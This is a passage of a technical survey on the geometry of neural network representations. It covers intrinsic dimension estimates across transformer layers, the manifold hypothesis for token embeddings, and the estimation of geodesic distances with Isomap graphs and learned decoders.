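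*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) proposed that the early rise occurs because a layer that shrinks one overlong coordinate lets the estimator detect the others. This fits a conjecture by Ansuini and colleagues, recounted in *Prune and distill* (2022), that the rise comes from removing low-level image properties such as luminosity and contrast. If brightness dominates the distances between images, the point cloud appears to extend in only a few directions, and removing brightness reveals the remaining variation. A network can therefore raise the estimate by discarding information. *Prune and distill* also reports that in the visual cortex of rats, the TwoNN estimate was lowest in the primary visual area, peaked two areas further on and then fell.

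The estimates may therefore track dimension at a scale, which is roughly the number of directions in which the cloud extends further than the spacing between neighbours. This number can rise from one layer to the next. Schulte and Rügamer propose that, at a minimum, future estimators should give results that do not rise across Lipschitz layers. The strip suggests that this requirement is too strict. With 1,000 points, the strip is practically indistinguishable from a line segment, so an estimator that met the requirement would have to report two dimensions for the strip without evidence for the second, or report only one for the square.

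### Attention and the last token

Attention updates each token's vector with a weighted mixture of other tokens' vectors, and the weights depend on the vectors. No single constant L works for all possible inputs. Schulte and Rügamer acknowledge this in an appendix, citing *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020), and point out that the theorem still holds on bounded sets of inputs. This restriction matters little, since a language model with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length has only finitely many inputs.

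*How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) proves that on such a set the constant for a sequence of n tokens is at most √n times a fixed factor, and that no better bound is possible for sequences of reasonable length. √n is about 4.5 for 20 tokens and 32 for 1,000. Normalisation layers can stretch distances more. They divide a vector by the standard deviation of its entries, with a small number, often 0.00001, added to prevent division by zero. With that value, they can stretch distances by a factor of about 316. The theorem requires only that the constant is finite, but the bounds multiply from layer to layer. If each of 32 layers at most doubles distances, the whole network could stretch some of them by a factor of up to about four billion.

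A more serious difficulty arises when the points are last-token vectors. The theorem requires each point to be a function of the corresponding point in the previous layer, but in a language model the last token's vector also depends on the previous layer's vectors for all earlier tokens. Schulte and Rügamer mention this dependence when they describe language models, but their theorem does not allow for it. For example, the prompts "The capital of France is" and "The colour of the sky is" end in the same token. Llama's embedding layer adds no information about position, so that token has the same vector in both prompts. The two vectors differ after one attention layer, so they cannot be a function of the embedding layer's last-token vector alone.

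A continuous example shows that even the true dimension can rise in this way. Suppose that a prompt consists of two independent numbers a and b, and that the last token starts as the vector (b, 0). A layer that copies a into the second coordinate turns it into (b, a). The last-token cloud then changes from a line segment to a square, so its pointwise dimension rises from 1 to 2. The theorem still applies if the vectors of all the tokens are treated together as a single point, and the dimension of that larger cloud is 2 throughout. For the last token alone, the theorem gives only an upper bound, the dimension of the whole input.

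Vision transformers are a real example. Schulte and Rügamer track the class token, an extra vector that the model attaches to every image and uses for its prediction. The token starts as the same learned vector for every image, so its cloud begins as a single point, with dimension zero. After the first attention layer the token depends on the image, so the cloud's true dimension rises if images are treated as a continuous set, as Schulte and Rügamer do. In convolutional networks such as ResNet-34, each point contains the layer's entire output, so the theorem applies as stated.

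### Dimension zero in language models

Schulte and Rügamer make a separate argument for language models that the last-token problem does not affect. It starts from the fact that a layer's possible activations form a countable set. A finite vocabulary allows only finitely many prompts of each length, so all the possible activations could be listed in a single sequence.

A probability distribution on a countable set gives each point that can occur some positive probability c. A ball of radius r around such a point has probability at least c, however small r is. As r goes to zero, the log of the ball's probability stays between log c and 0 while log r goes to minus infinity, so their ratio goes to zero. The pointwise dimension is therefore zero at every layer. The proof treats each vector as a function of the whole prompt and uses no Lipschitz constant.

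The pointwise dimension of a language model's activations is therefore zero at every layer. Any positive estimate of it is wrong, and a rise or fall in the estimates across layers does not reflect a change in pointwise dimension.

Schulte and Rügamer do not extend the argument to images. They reason that one can imagine a smooth transition between two images but not between two tokens, and they regard the finite precision of pixels as a technical approximation. But the number of possible stored images of a given size is also finite, so treating them as samples from a continuum ignores what happens at the smallest distances. Researchers can treat text the same way at distances large enough for the activations of many prompts to resemble a continuous cloud.

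### Neighbour distances, norms and entropy

The hump recurs in independently trained models, so something about the layers must produce it. To find the cause, Schulte and Rügamer examined the last-token vectors of the 10,000 prompts they had used to compute Gride profiles for Llama, Mistral and Pythia. The distances between neighbours grew over the layers of all three models. In the early layers, the distances to the first and second neighbours grew by about as much as those to the 32nd and 64th.

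Adding the same amount to two distances moves their ratio closer to one, which raises the estimated dimension. Suppose the 32nd and 64th neighbours of a point are 10 and 11 units away. Their ratio is 1.1, which gives an estimated dimension of log 2 / log 1.1 ≈ 7.3. If both distances grow by 10, they become 20 and 21, and the estimate rises to 14.2. In later layers, the distances to farther neighbours grew slightly faster, and the estimates fell a little. This arithmetic explains the shape of the profile, but not why the distances change.

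The ambient dimension cannot be the cause, because it is 4,096 at every layer of all three models. Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, is also unlikely to be the cause. Its average over pairs of prompts changed little between layers, staying near 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and near 0.8 in Pythia.

The vectors' norms, or lengths, grew, and their curves closely resembled those of the neighbour distances. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that the model has to add each prompt's context to the last-token vector to predict the next token, which moves different prompts apart. But longer vectors alone cannot raise the estimates. If every vector doubles in length, neighbours at 10 and 11 units move to 20 and 22, and the suggested dimension remains 7.3.

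The steady cosine similarity makes the growth in norms an even weaker explanation for the rise in dimension estimates. Two vectors of length n whose cosine is s lie n√(2(1 − s)) apart, so if s stays fixed, typical distances grow in proportion to n and their ratios do not change. The rise must come from changes among near neighbours, which barely affect an average over all pairs. Convolutional networks are further evidence against the norm explanation, since their vectors tend to get shorter with depth while the estimates still rise in the early layers.

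Schulte and Rügamer recognise that the expansion may be uneven, and they use von Neumann entropy to examine how it is distributed. One subtracts the average vector, computes the variance along each principal direction, and divides by the total to get shares p₁, p₂, … that sum to 1. The entropy is

S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

S equals log m if the variance spreads evenly over m directions, and is smaller if a few directions dominate. In all three language models, S rose strongly in the early layers and fell in the later ones, much like the Gride estimates. The match was similar in vision transformers and convolutional networks. Schulte and Rügamer therefore suggest that the dimension profiles reflect how evenly variance spreads over linear directions.

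The strip supports this reading. As its width grows from 0.00001 to 1, the estimated dimension rises from 1 to 2 and S rises from almost 0 to log 2 ≈ 0.69. Entropy depends on relative widths, not on the limit of small distances, so it can rise across layers without contradicting the theorem.

The two measures can also differ widely. The ten-coordinate curve x(θ) from the discussion of linear dimension has S = log 10, the largest value possible in ten dimensions, but a dense sample of it has an estimated dimension near 1. Matching profiles are therefore not enough to show that the spread of variance causes the hump. Two sets of findings are evidence that it doesn't fully explain the hump.

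Ansuini and colleagues reported that the hump they found in image classifiers did not appear in linear estimates such as principal component analysis. Part of the disagreement may come from summarising the same variances differently. Suppose one direction has half the variance and fifty others have 1% each. The exponential of the entropy S is then about 14, the participation ratio is 3.9, and it takes 41 directions to reach 90% of the variance. Two such summaries could rank a network's layers differently. But Ansuini and colleagues also found no hump in representations they had artificially linearised. If linearising preserved the variance in each direction, the spread of variance cannot by itself produce the hump.

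The other finding comes from language models. In *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) varied how far the text in a dataset was built from reusable parts. They report that nonlinear estimates of intrinsic dimension reflected semantic aspects of composition, while linear dimension reflected superficial ones. If neighbour-based estimates captured only the spread of variance, we would expect both kinds of estimate to respond alike. Entropy probably explains only part of the hump.

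### What remains of the abstraction phase

The abstraction phase that Cheng and colleagues describe is a band of layers with high estimated dimension. In four of their five models it begins around layer 6 or 7 and is mostly over by layer 20 of 32. In OPT-6.7B it runs from about layer 17 to layer 23. Most of their evidence about what happens in this band does not depend on the dimension estimates.

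Probes, which are small classifiers trained to read properties of a sentence from each layer's vectors, became less accurate at detecting sentence length and the presence of particular words as the estimated dimension rose. Probes for whether a sentence was well-formed, made sense, and described events in a plausible order were generally at or near their most accurate within the band. The accuracy of sentiment and toxicity classifiers also levelled off there. A passage's nearest neighbours in the band were often far from it in the first layer, but they were largely the same across models. These results would hold even if the dimension estimates were meaningless.

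The estimates do seem to respond to something the networks learn. Cheng and colleagues found no peak in untrained models, and in Pythia the peak grew during training. Ansuini and colleagues found no hump in image classifiers that were untrained or trained on random labels. They also found that the estimate for the last hidden layer predicted accuracy on new images. In Cheng and Antonello (2024), *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, a layer's estimated dimension corresponded strongly to how well its activations predicted brain responses to language. An estimate can therefore be a useful index of processing even if it isn't the dimension of any manifold.

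The evidence that high dimension itself matters is weaker. The probes for grammar and meaning stayed accurate in the layers after the band, where the dimension estimates had fallen, so a model does not need a high-dimensional cloud to retain this information. Cheng and colleagues compared the peaks with surprisal, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. Models with higher peaks tended to have lower surprisal (correlation −0.46, p = 0.09), and so did models with earlier peaks (correlation 0.65 between onset and surprisal, p = 0.01). But these correlations rest on only 15 data points, from five models and three collections of text, and points from the same model are not independent.

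Valeriani and colleagues, in contrast, located semantic information in the low-dimensional layers that follow the peak. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference partly to methods, since Valeriani and colleagues averaged all token vectors and used a nearest-neighbour classifier. Cheng and colleagues also call for experiments that remove layers or limit their dimension, which could test whether the expansion has a function. Doimo likewise leaves the relation between dimension and semantic content to future research.

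A weaker interpretation is still consistent with the theorem. At the spacing of 10,000 prompts, the last-token cloud spreads into more directions as the vectors incorporate context, and into fewer as the model approaches its output. Cheng and colleagues already tied their figures to a scale by choosing, by eye, a range of neighbours over which the estimate was stable. Their account is also close to Schulte and Rügamer's suggestion that added context moves the prompts apart. The profiles cannot, however, support the literal claim that the layers add dimensions to a manifold and later remove them.

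### Irregular points among token embeddings

A single dimension per layer is informative only if the layer's point cloud has roughly the same dimension everywhere. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* tests this for the vectors that enter the first layer. For each token, the test counts how many other tokens lie within distance r and plots the log of the count against log r. The slope is the dimension at that distance. On a manifold, the slope should stay constant at small radii.

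A second, more permissive test allows the cloud to be a fibre bundle, in which every point of one manifold has a copy of another space attached to it. The narrow strip is an example, because each point along its length has a short cross-section attached. Its slope is 2 at radii below the width and 1 at larger radii. In a fibre bundle the slope may fall as the radius grows but may not rise. The slope does rise in a cloud where a line runs into a wider region, which is not a fibre bundle, because small balls around a point on the line contain only the line and larger ones reach the region.

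| Model | Tokens | Fail manifold test | Fail fibre-bundle test | Median dimension, smaller radii | Median dimension, larger radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 19 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 1 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 3 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 108 | 5 |

At a strict significance level that corrects for the number of tests, some tokens fail in all four models, but only about one in a thousand. One failure is enough to reject the hypothesis that the whole vocabulary lies on a smooth manifold, but a pass is not evidence of smoothness. The median dimensions are at least as informative as the failures. In GPT-2, the median falls from 389 to 14 as the radius grows, and at the smaller radii the dimensions of the middle half of the tokens range from 20 to 531.

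The test is valid only at radii below the manifold's reach, which the researchers estimated by inspecting plots for a random sample of tokens. The failures therefore rule out manifolds with a large reach, but not sharply curved ones. They also don't show what structure the cloud has instead. Several of the failing tokens, such as "affect", "monitor" and "wins", have more than one meaning or grammatical role, and *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* suggests ambiguity as one source of the irregularities. These examples are weak evidence, because many common English words are ambiguous.

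The test assumes that the tokens are a sample from some larger continuous space, whereas Schulte and Rügamer's zero-dimension argument treats the finite set of tokens as the whole space.

Mabrok accepts the result for the embedding layer but assumes a smooth, connected manifold at every later layer, and cites low dimension estimates as confirmation. These estimates cannot confirm the assumption, because TwoNN returns a number for almost any cloud, smooth or not. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* also proves that, under certain conditions, irregularities persist into the output of almost any transformer. Mistral and Pythia meet these conditions with either set of dimension estimates, but GPT-2 and Llemma meet them only with the estimates from larger radii. The theorem concerns whole sequences of tokens, so it does not settle whether the last-token cloud at a particular layer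 is smooth.

Irregular points also affect distances. If the reach is small, the geodesic distance between two tokens can be very unstable and may have little to do with how similar their meanings are. Some of the same researchers had earlier found tokens whose neighbourhoods have dimension zero. These tokens are isolated, so no path within the set connects them to any other token.

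## Geodesic distance from neighbourhood graphs

A sample of activations is a set of separate points with no paths between them, so researchers usually estimate geodesic distances by building a neighbourhood graph, which joins each point to its nearest neighbours. A smooth manifold is almost flat between close neighbours, so the chord distance between them is nearly the geodesic distance. The length of a long geodesic is then roughly the sum of the lengths of many short chords.

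### The Isomap procedure

The best-known version is Isomap, from *A Global Geometric Framework for Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction* (Tenenbaum, de Silva and Langford, 2000). It begins by joining each point either to its k nearest neighbours or to every point within a fixed radius r, and gives each edge a length equal to the chord distance between its ends. It then finds the shortest path along edges between every pair of points. One simple way is to fill a table with the edge lengths, put infinity where two points share no edge, and go through the points one at a time. For each point m, the algorithm replaces every entry d(i, j) with

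min { d(i, j), d(i, m) + d(m, j) },

so the entry falls whenever a route through m is shorter. Once every point has served as m, the table contains the graph distances. The final step places the points on a low-dimensional map whose straight-line distances match the graph distances as closely as possible. Someone who wants only the distances can stop before the map.

Twelve points are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, and each is joined to its two nearest neighbours. Each edge is 0.518 long, and the shortest path between opposite points has six edges, so the graph distance between them is 3.11. Their geodesic distance along the circle is 3.14, and their straight-line distance is 2.

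Isomap can recover low-dimensional structure even when the ambient dimension is large. Tenenbaum and colleagues applied it, with k = 6 neighbours, to 698 synthetic pictures of a face, each with 4,096 pixels. The map's three coordinates correlated with the face's left-right pose (0.99), its up-down pose (0.90) and the direction of the light (0.92).

### Convergence conditions

A graph distance can underestimate the geodesic distance because each edge cuts straight across a bend, or overestimate it because the path has to zigzag between the sampled points. Arias-Castro and Le Gouic (2017) bound both errors in *Unconstrained and Curvature-Constrained Shortest-Path Distances and their Approximation*, building on a proof that Bernstein and colleagues wrote for Isomap in 2000.

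Write d_M for the geodesic distance and d_G for the distance in a graph that joins all points within r of each other. The zigzag error depends on the sampling gap h, the largest distance from any place on the manifold to the nearest sample point. If h ≤ r/4, then

d_G ≤ (1 + 4h/r) · d_M.

The bending error depends on r₀, the radius of the tightest bend that any geodesic makes in the ambient space. If r ≤ r₀/3, and r is also below a limit s₀, then

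d_M ≤ (1 + 0.2 · (r/r₀)²) · d_G.

The limit s₀ is the branch separation. Two points less than s₀ apart in a straight line are at most πr₀ apart along the manifold, so an edge shorter than s₀ cannot connect a point to a distant fold.

The edges must therefore be long compared with the gaps in the sample, but short compared with the bends and the space between folds. Both errors vanish as the sample grows, provided that r shrinks more slowly than h. For graphs with a fixed radius, *Rehabilitating Isomap* (2020) proves that this convergence is uniform over all pairs of points. Graphs of k nearest neighbours are harder to analyse, although researchers often prefer them in practice. The two upper limits on edge length correspond to the two ways a manifold can have a small reach, which are tight bending and a bottleneck. *Optimal Reach Estimation and Metric Learning* (Aamari, Berenfeld and Levrard,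 2022) distinguishes these two cases and derives optimal bounds for estimating geodesic distances.

The zigzag error disappears on a curve, because every sample point between two others lies on the direct route. It matters from two dimensions upwards, where the number of points needed for a dense sample grows quickly with dimension. Suppose the manifold is a flat d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, r = 1/3, and the zigzag error must stay below 10%, which requires h = 1/120. Balls of radius h around the sample points then have to cover the cube, so the number of points must be at least the cube's volume divided by the volume of one ball.

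| Intrinsic dimension | Minimum number of points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60 |
| 2 | 4,600 |
| 3 | 410,000 |
| 10 | 2.4 × 10²⁰ |

Random samples need more points, because they leave uneven gaps. The bound covers the worst case, so actual errors may be smaller, but guaranteeing even a 50% tolerance in ten dimensions requires more than 10¹³ points. Mabrok's clouds had about 1,800 points and estimated dimensions of up to 22, so this kind of guarantee can't apply to them. It is more realistic for a single concept whose values form a curve, such as the year.

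### Fragments and false shortcuts

If k is too small, the graph splits into disconnected pieces, and the distance between points in different pieces is infinite. Tenenbaum and colleagues suggest deleting the few points not connected to the main piece. This works for outliers but not for clusters. If each day of the week had 1,000 activations in a tight cluster, the ten nearest neighbours of a Monday activation would all be Monday activations, and the graph would have at least seven pieces.

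If k is too large, some edges connect points that are far apart along the manifold. Balasubramanian and Schwartz (2002), in *The Isomap Algorithm and Topological Stability*, demonstrated this on the Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled into a spiral, which the inventors of Isomap had used as an example. With 1,000 points and a neighbourhood radius of 5, Isomap unrolled the clean sheet correctly, but after a little noise was added, the same radius gave a map with gross folds. One false edge can do great damage because it shortens the paths between many pairs of points.

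In a reply published with the criticism, Isomap's inventors obtained a correct map from equally noisy data with radii between 4.3 and 4.6. They recommended trying a range of radii and watching both the share of points outside the largest piece of the graph, which rises when the radius is too small, and the mismatch between the graph distances and the map, which jumps when false shortcuts appear. When there were 1,000 points, this procedure tolerated noise of up to about 12% of the distance between turns of the roll, and 20% when there were 2,000. It works best for manifolds that can be flattened without stretching. No flat map matches the distances on a sphere, so some mismatch occurs there even without shortcuts.

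Later methods try to identify the false edges directly. In *Recovering Manifold Structure Using Ollivier-Ricci Curvature*, Saidi, Hickok and Blumberg (2024) call an edge a shortcut if its ends, once projected onto the manifold, are more than (π + 1)r₀ apart along the manifold. They score each edge by how closely the neighbours of one end connect to the neighbours of the other. Shortcuts tend to score low because the neighbours of their two ends have little connection except through the shortcut, while the ends of an ordinary edge tend to share neighbours. The algorithm provisionally removes low-scoring edges, then puts back any whose ends are still close together in the remaining graph.

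A fixed threshold can miss some shortcuts, so *EmbedOR* (Saidi, Hickok and colleagues, 2025) lengthens suspicious edges by varying amounts instead of deleting them. The resulting distances no longer estimate length. For two points in the same connected part of the manifold, the paper's theorem allows any value between a seventh of the chord distance and the full geodesic distance. The 2024 definition of a shortcut also misses some cases. No two points on a circle are more than πr₀ apart along it, so no edge qualifies, even though an edge across the diameter of a unit circle reduces a distance of 3.14 to 2.

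### The test circle as a graph

The theory behind the pruning method requires every noise vector to be shorter than r₀/3. On the test circle r₀ is 1 and the noise vectors are about 1.28 long. Li, Kluger and Landa (2025), in *Recovering the Euclidean Geometry of High-Dimensional Data Under Heterogeneous Noise*, write the squared distance between two noisy points as

‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖² = ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² + qᵢ + qⱼ + a fluctuation,

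where x is a true position, y the observed one, and q the squared length of the noise. For the test circle, qᵢ + qⱼ is always close to 3.28, so true distances between almost 0 and 2 become observed distances between about 1.81 and 2.70. This narrowing is called the concentration of distances.

Now consider a path from one point to the opposite one in m equal hops. Each hop has a true chord of 2 sin(π/2m), so the path's length in the noisy cloud is about

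m · √(4 sin²(π/2m) + 3.28).

The path length would approach the half-circumference of 3.14 as m grows if not for the 3.28, which makes every edge at least 1.81 long. Shorter hops therefore make the total path longer. The table gives the result for several radii, ignoring the fluctuations.

| Radius r | Hops needed | Graph distance between opposite points |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 1 | 2.7 |
| 2.4 | 2 | 4.6 |
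| 2.1 | 3 | 6.2 |
| 2.0 | 4 | 7.9 |

No radius gives 3.14, because the estimate jumps from 2.7 to 4.6. Reducing the radius, which rescued the Swiss roll, makes the error larger.

A graph of ten nearest neighbours gives an even larger error. If the fluctuations are Gaussian and there are 10,000 points, the ten neighbours of a point have true positions about 0.1 away from it, but each edge is about 1.77 long. Going halfway round the circle takes at least ten edges, so the graph distance is around 20. Dividing by the observed chord of 2.70 gives a distortion ratio (geodesic distance over straight-line distance) of about 7, whereas the true ratio is 1.57. The graph still has the right shape, because its edges join only nearby parts of the circle and the number of hops grows steadily with the angle between two points. The graph distances would therefore correlate strongly with the true ones but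 be about six times too long.

How badly noise distorts a graph depends on the total size of the noise relative to the signal. In their reply, Isomap's inventors reported that the faces kept their correct arrangement when the noise in each pixel was up to 70% of that pixel's standard deviation. At that upper limit, the total variance of the noise was about half that of the clean images. For the test circle, the total variance of the noise is 1.64 times that of the clean circle.

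Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023), in *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*, tested a method that detects loops by growing balls around data points, using a noisy circle of 1,000 points in 50 dimensions. With chord distances, the method no longer found the loop once the noise in each coordinate reached about 0.2. Graph distances helped only modestly, probably because a single edge across the circle can destroy the loop. Distances based on random walks along the graph worked much better, because they draw on all edges rather than one shortest path. One of these, effective resistance, treats the edges as electrical resistors. It is robust but does not measure length. On a circle, current flows both ways round, so the resistance to a point a quarter of the way round is three quarters of the resistance to the opposite point, although that point is only half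 as far away.

### Hubs

Noise also makes some points appear in too many neighbour lists. A point with a small q is closer to every other point, whatever its true position. Li and colleagues call these points hubs and attribute them to differences in noise strength between points. If one point on the test circle has a noise vector of length 0.8 instead of 1.28, its squared distance to a point with true chord c is about c² + 2.28, while two ordinary points with the same true position have a squared distance of 3.28. The less noisy point can displace the true neighbours of points up to 1 away, which make up a third of the circle. Any two of those points are then two hops apart through the hub.

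Even equal noise in every coordinate produces mild hubs. By the same Gaussian calculation, a typical point in the graph of ten nearest neighbours appears in two or three neighbour lists, while a point whose noise vector is only 2% shorter than average appears in about 70.

### Projection and other corrections

The test circle's projection onto its two leading principal components is nearly free of noise. In a graph with radius 0.2 on this projection, opposite points are about 3.0 apart, slightly below 3.14 because the path can follow the inner edge of the noisy ring.

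Projection shortens paths whether it removes noise or structure, so a shorter estimate is not necessarily a better one. The ten-coordinate curve x(θ), which has no noise, is 46.6 long. Its first two coordinates trace a circle of length 6.28, so a graph built on them would underestimate lengths by a factor of 7.4. The last two coordinates go round a circle five times as θ goes round once, so points 72 degrees apart in θ project to the same point, and a graph built on these coordinates would join them. All ten coordinates have the same variance, so principal component analysis gives no reason to prefer one pair over another.

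Li and colleagues instead correct the distances, without assuming that the signal lies in a few linear directions. They pair up the points to minimise the total squared distance. Each point's noise level q contributes equally to this total under any pairing, so it does not affect which pairing is best, and the best pairing tends to match points that really are close. The observed squared distance between matched points i and j is therefore about qᵢ + qⱼ, and several rounds of matching give enough equations to estimate each q and subtract it. With 1,000 points on a noisy circle in 10,000 dimensions, the corrected distances stayed close to the true ones.

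On the test circle, subtracting 3.28 would still leave fluctuations of about 0.07, as large as the true squared distance between points 0.27 apart. A graph built on corrected distances could then underestimate lengths, because shortest paths would tend to use edges that came out too short. Where labels exist, averaging reduces both kinds of error. Wurgaft and colleagues measure distances along curves fitted through labelled averages.

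### Path length and concept distance

Studies of language models already use graph distances. *A Navigable Manifold of Hypothesized Consciousness-Spectrum States in Language Model Representations* (2026) joins sentence embeddings to their nearest neighbours and treats shortest paths as approximate geodesics, citing the manifold hypothesis. Modell and colleagues offer a theory of what such distances might mean. They treat a concept as a metric space, which is a set of values with a distance between each pair. For example, the concept of a year could be the set of years from 1900 to 1999, with distance |z − z′| between years z and z′.

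Their theory has two hypotheses. Under the continuous correspondence hypothesis, each value z has its own unit vector φ(z), and the map φ is continuous and one-to-one. If the set of values is closed and bounded, the vectors then form a shape with the same topology as the concept, so an interval becomes a curve and a circle becomes a loop. The other hypothesis is that cosine similarity reflects distance. For values that are close enough together,

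cosine similarity of φ(z) and φ(z′) = g(d(z, z′)²),

where g has continuous second derivatives and g′(0) < 0. Similarity therefore falls as distance grows, and it does so at the same rate everywhere in the concept.

The theorem says that if a path through the concept has length L, the corresponding path through representation space has length

√(−2g′(0)) · L.

The result follows from summing the lengths of ever smaller steps. For unit vectors, the squared chord distance is 2 minus twice the cosine similarity. Since g(0) = 1, a small step d in the concept has a squared chord distance of 2 − 2g(d²) ≈ −2g′(0)d², so its length is about √(−2g′(0)) · d. On a circle of radius 1, the cosine similarity is cos d ≈ 1 − d²/2, so g′(0) = −½ and the factor is 1, as expected.

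This relation can be hard to see in chord distances. If the cosine similarity is exp(−d²/2), the factor is again 1, and two values 10 apart have a geodesic distance of 10 but a chord distance of only 1.41, almost the same as for two values 5 apart.

Most of the theorem's conclusion follows from the second hypothesis, which already fixes the length of every short step. For a one-dimensional concept, some distance always satisfies the theorem, because we can define the distance between two values as the length of the smooth curve between their vectors. So the theory is informative only if a simple distance, preferably one chosen in advance, fits the data.

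### Colours, years and dates

Modell and colleagues tested three concepts: colours, dates and years. They used an OpenAI model to embed sentences about a named colour and phrases such as "1st January" in 3,072 dimensions. For years they used the year-related part of GPT-2's layer 7 activations, which a sparse autoencoder had extracted. For each concept they built a k-nearest-neighbour graph with the smallest k that kept it connected.

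For the vectors representing years, they set k to 10, although 2 would be enough on an evenly spaced curve without noise. To test the order, they ranked the points by graph distance from the average vector for 1900. The Kendall correlation between this ranking and calendar order was 0.97, where 1 would mean that every pair is in the right order. To test length, they compared graph distances with concept distances over all pairs.

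| Concept | Concept distance | Fit with graph distance |
|---|---|---|
| Colours | angle between hues | weak |
| Years | difference in years | no clear linear relation |
| Years | difference in log(2019 − year) | Pearson correlation 0.99 |
| Dates | days apart around the year | Pearson correlation 0.97 |

The two rows for years show why order and length need separate tests. Both distances put the years in the same order, so the rank correlation is 0.97 for either. But on the logarithmic scale the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. The rank correlation supports the continuous correspondence hypothesis, which concerns topology, but does not test the theorem, which concerns length. The correlation of 0.99 is evidence about length, but Modell and colleagues adopted the logarithmic scale after the plain one had failed. GPT-2's release date is a plausible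 reason for using the logarithmic scale, but the scale still needs to be tested on other models or other years.

Modell and colleagues report that the text embeddings matched a simple distance only after projection onto a few principal components. They doubt that the discarded components are mostly noise, because many show clear structure, and suggest that the model's representation of similarity is richer than a colour wheel or calendar can capture. The evidence for the theorem therefore comes from selected parts of the representation. They also warn that false shortcuts can cause enormous errors and that one often has to prune the graph by hand. This risks removing edges because they disagree with the expected shape.

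Pearson correlation does not depend on the size of the slope, so even a correlation of 1 would not establish the theorem's constant. For example, distances in the noisy test circle's ten-neighbour graph would correlate strongly with the true distances, even though they are about six times the correct length. A stricter test would estimate √(−2g′(0)) from the cosine similarities of close pairs and check whether graph distance rises with concept distance at that rate.

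## Geodesic distance from a learned decoder

A path through a neighbourhood graph connects noisy data points, so each step adds some noise to its length. An alternative is to fit a smooth surface to the points and measure distance along it. The surface usually comes from a decoder, a learned function f that maps a few latent coordinates z to a point x in the data space. Most work on this method concerns images and body poses, but the mathematics is the same for activations. *Curveball Steering* (2026) applies it to a language model, averaging over several decoders.

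### Variational autoencoders

An autoencoder trains a decoder together with an encoder, which maps each data point to latent coordinates called its code. In a variational autoencoder, or VAE, the encoder gives each data point a small Gaussian cloud of codes, with mean mⱼ and standard deviation sⱼ in latent coordinate j. Training draws a random code z from this cloud and minimises the average of

‖x − f(z)‖² / 2τ² + β · ½ Σ (mⱼ² + sⱼ² − 1 − log sⱼ²).

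The first term penalises poor reconstructions, and τ is the assumed noise in each output coordinate. The second term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It compares the cloud with a standard Gaussian, called the prior, and equals zero when every mⱼ is 0 and every sⱼ is 1. The weight β is 1 in the standard version.

The random draws make nearby codes decode to similar points, and the second term packs the codes around the origin. Chen, Klushyn and colleagues point out in *Metrics for Deep Generative Models* (2018) that this pushes together groups of data that are separated by wide gaps in the data space. Straight-line distances between codes can therefore be misleading. Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg show in *Latent Space Oddity* (2017) that in a VAE trained on handwritten 0s and 1s, the code of a digit near the class boundary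 can be closer to the other class than to a distant member of its own. They propose measuring distances after decoding.

### The length of a decoded step

Let J(z) be the Jacobian of the decoder, the matrix whose columns are the derivatives of f with respect to each latent coordinate. A small latent step v moves the decoded point by about Jv, and the squared length of that movement is

(Jv)ᵀ(Jv) = vᵀJᵀJv.

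The matrix G(z) = J(z)ᵀJ(z) is the decoder pullback metric, which gives a latent step the length of its image under the decoder. With 4,096 output coordinates and two latent ones, J is a 4,096 × 2 matrix and G is 2 × 2. For a latent path z(t) with velocity ż(t), where t runs from 0 to 1, the length and the energy are

L = ∫ √(żᵀGż) dt and E = ∫ żᵀGż dt.

The decoder f(z) = (cos 2z, sin 2z) wraps a line around a circle of radius 1. Its Jacobian is (−2 sin 2z, 2 cos 2z), so G = 4 everywhere and decoding doubles lengths along the curve. The codes 0 and 1 are 1 apart in latent space. Their decoded points are 2 apart along the arc and 2 sin 1 ≈ 1.68 apart in a straight line.

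To find a geodesic, one usually minimises energy instead of length. Length does not depend on how fast one travels the path, so infinitely many parametrisations of the same path have the same length. Energy is never less than the squared length, and equals it only at constant speed. On the arc of length 2, constant speed gives an energy of 4, while covering 0.2 in the first half of the time and 1.8 in the second gives 6.56. Minimising energy therefore finds a short path and spaces its points evenly.

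The usual algorithm encodes the two endpoints, places points z₀, …, z_K along a path between them, and adjusts the interior points by gradient descent to minimise

K · Σ ‖f(z_k) − f(z_{k−1})‖².

The length is then the sum of the distances between consecutive decoded points. In the circle example, four equal steps give 1.98, close to the true 2. Shao, Kumar and Fletcher (2017), in *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models*, represent the path as a sequence of points. Syrota, Moreno-Muñoz and Hauberg (2024), in *Decoder ensembling for learned latent geometries*, use cubic splines, which are smooth curves with a few adjustable coefficients. They advise against solving the differential equation for geodesics, which is generally unstable on learned manifolds, and against using a grid over the latent space, because its size grows exponentially with the dimension of the space.

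The discretised energy can be computed from decoded points alone, without computing G. This is useful in large latent spaces, where *Latent Diffusion Inversion Requires Understanding the Latent Space* (2025) found it intractable to compute all the singular values of J and estimated only the largest. Gradient descent can still converge to a path that isn't the shortest. If two points lie a quarter-turn apart on a ring of radius 1, a search that starts with the long way round may stay on it and give a distance of 4.71 instead of 1.57.

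### Relabelling the latent space

Decoded length does not depend on the choice of latent coordinates. In the circle example, replacing z with w = eᶻ changes the decoder to (cos(2 log w), sin(2 log w)) and the metric to 4/w². The codes z = 0, 1 and 2 become w = 1, 2.72 and 7.39, so the two latent gaps, which were both 1, are now 1.72 and 4.67. The arc length across each gap is still 2, because ∫ (2/w) dw equals 2 both from 1 to e and from e to e².

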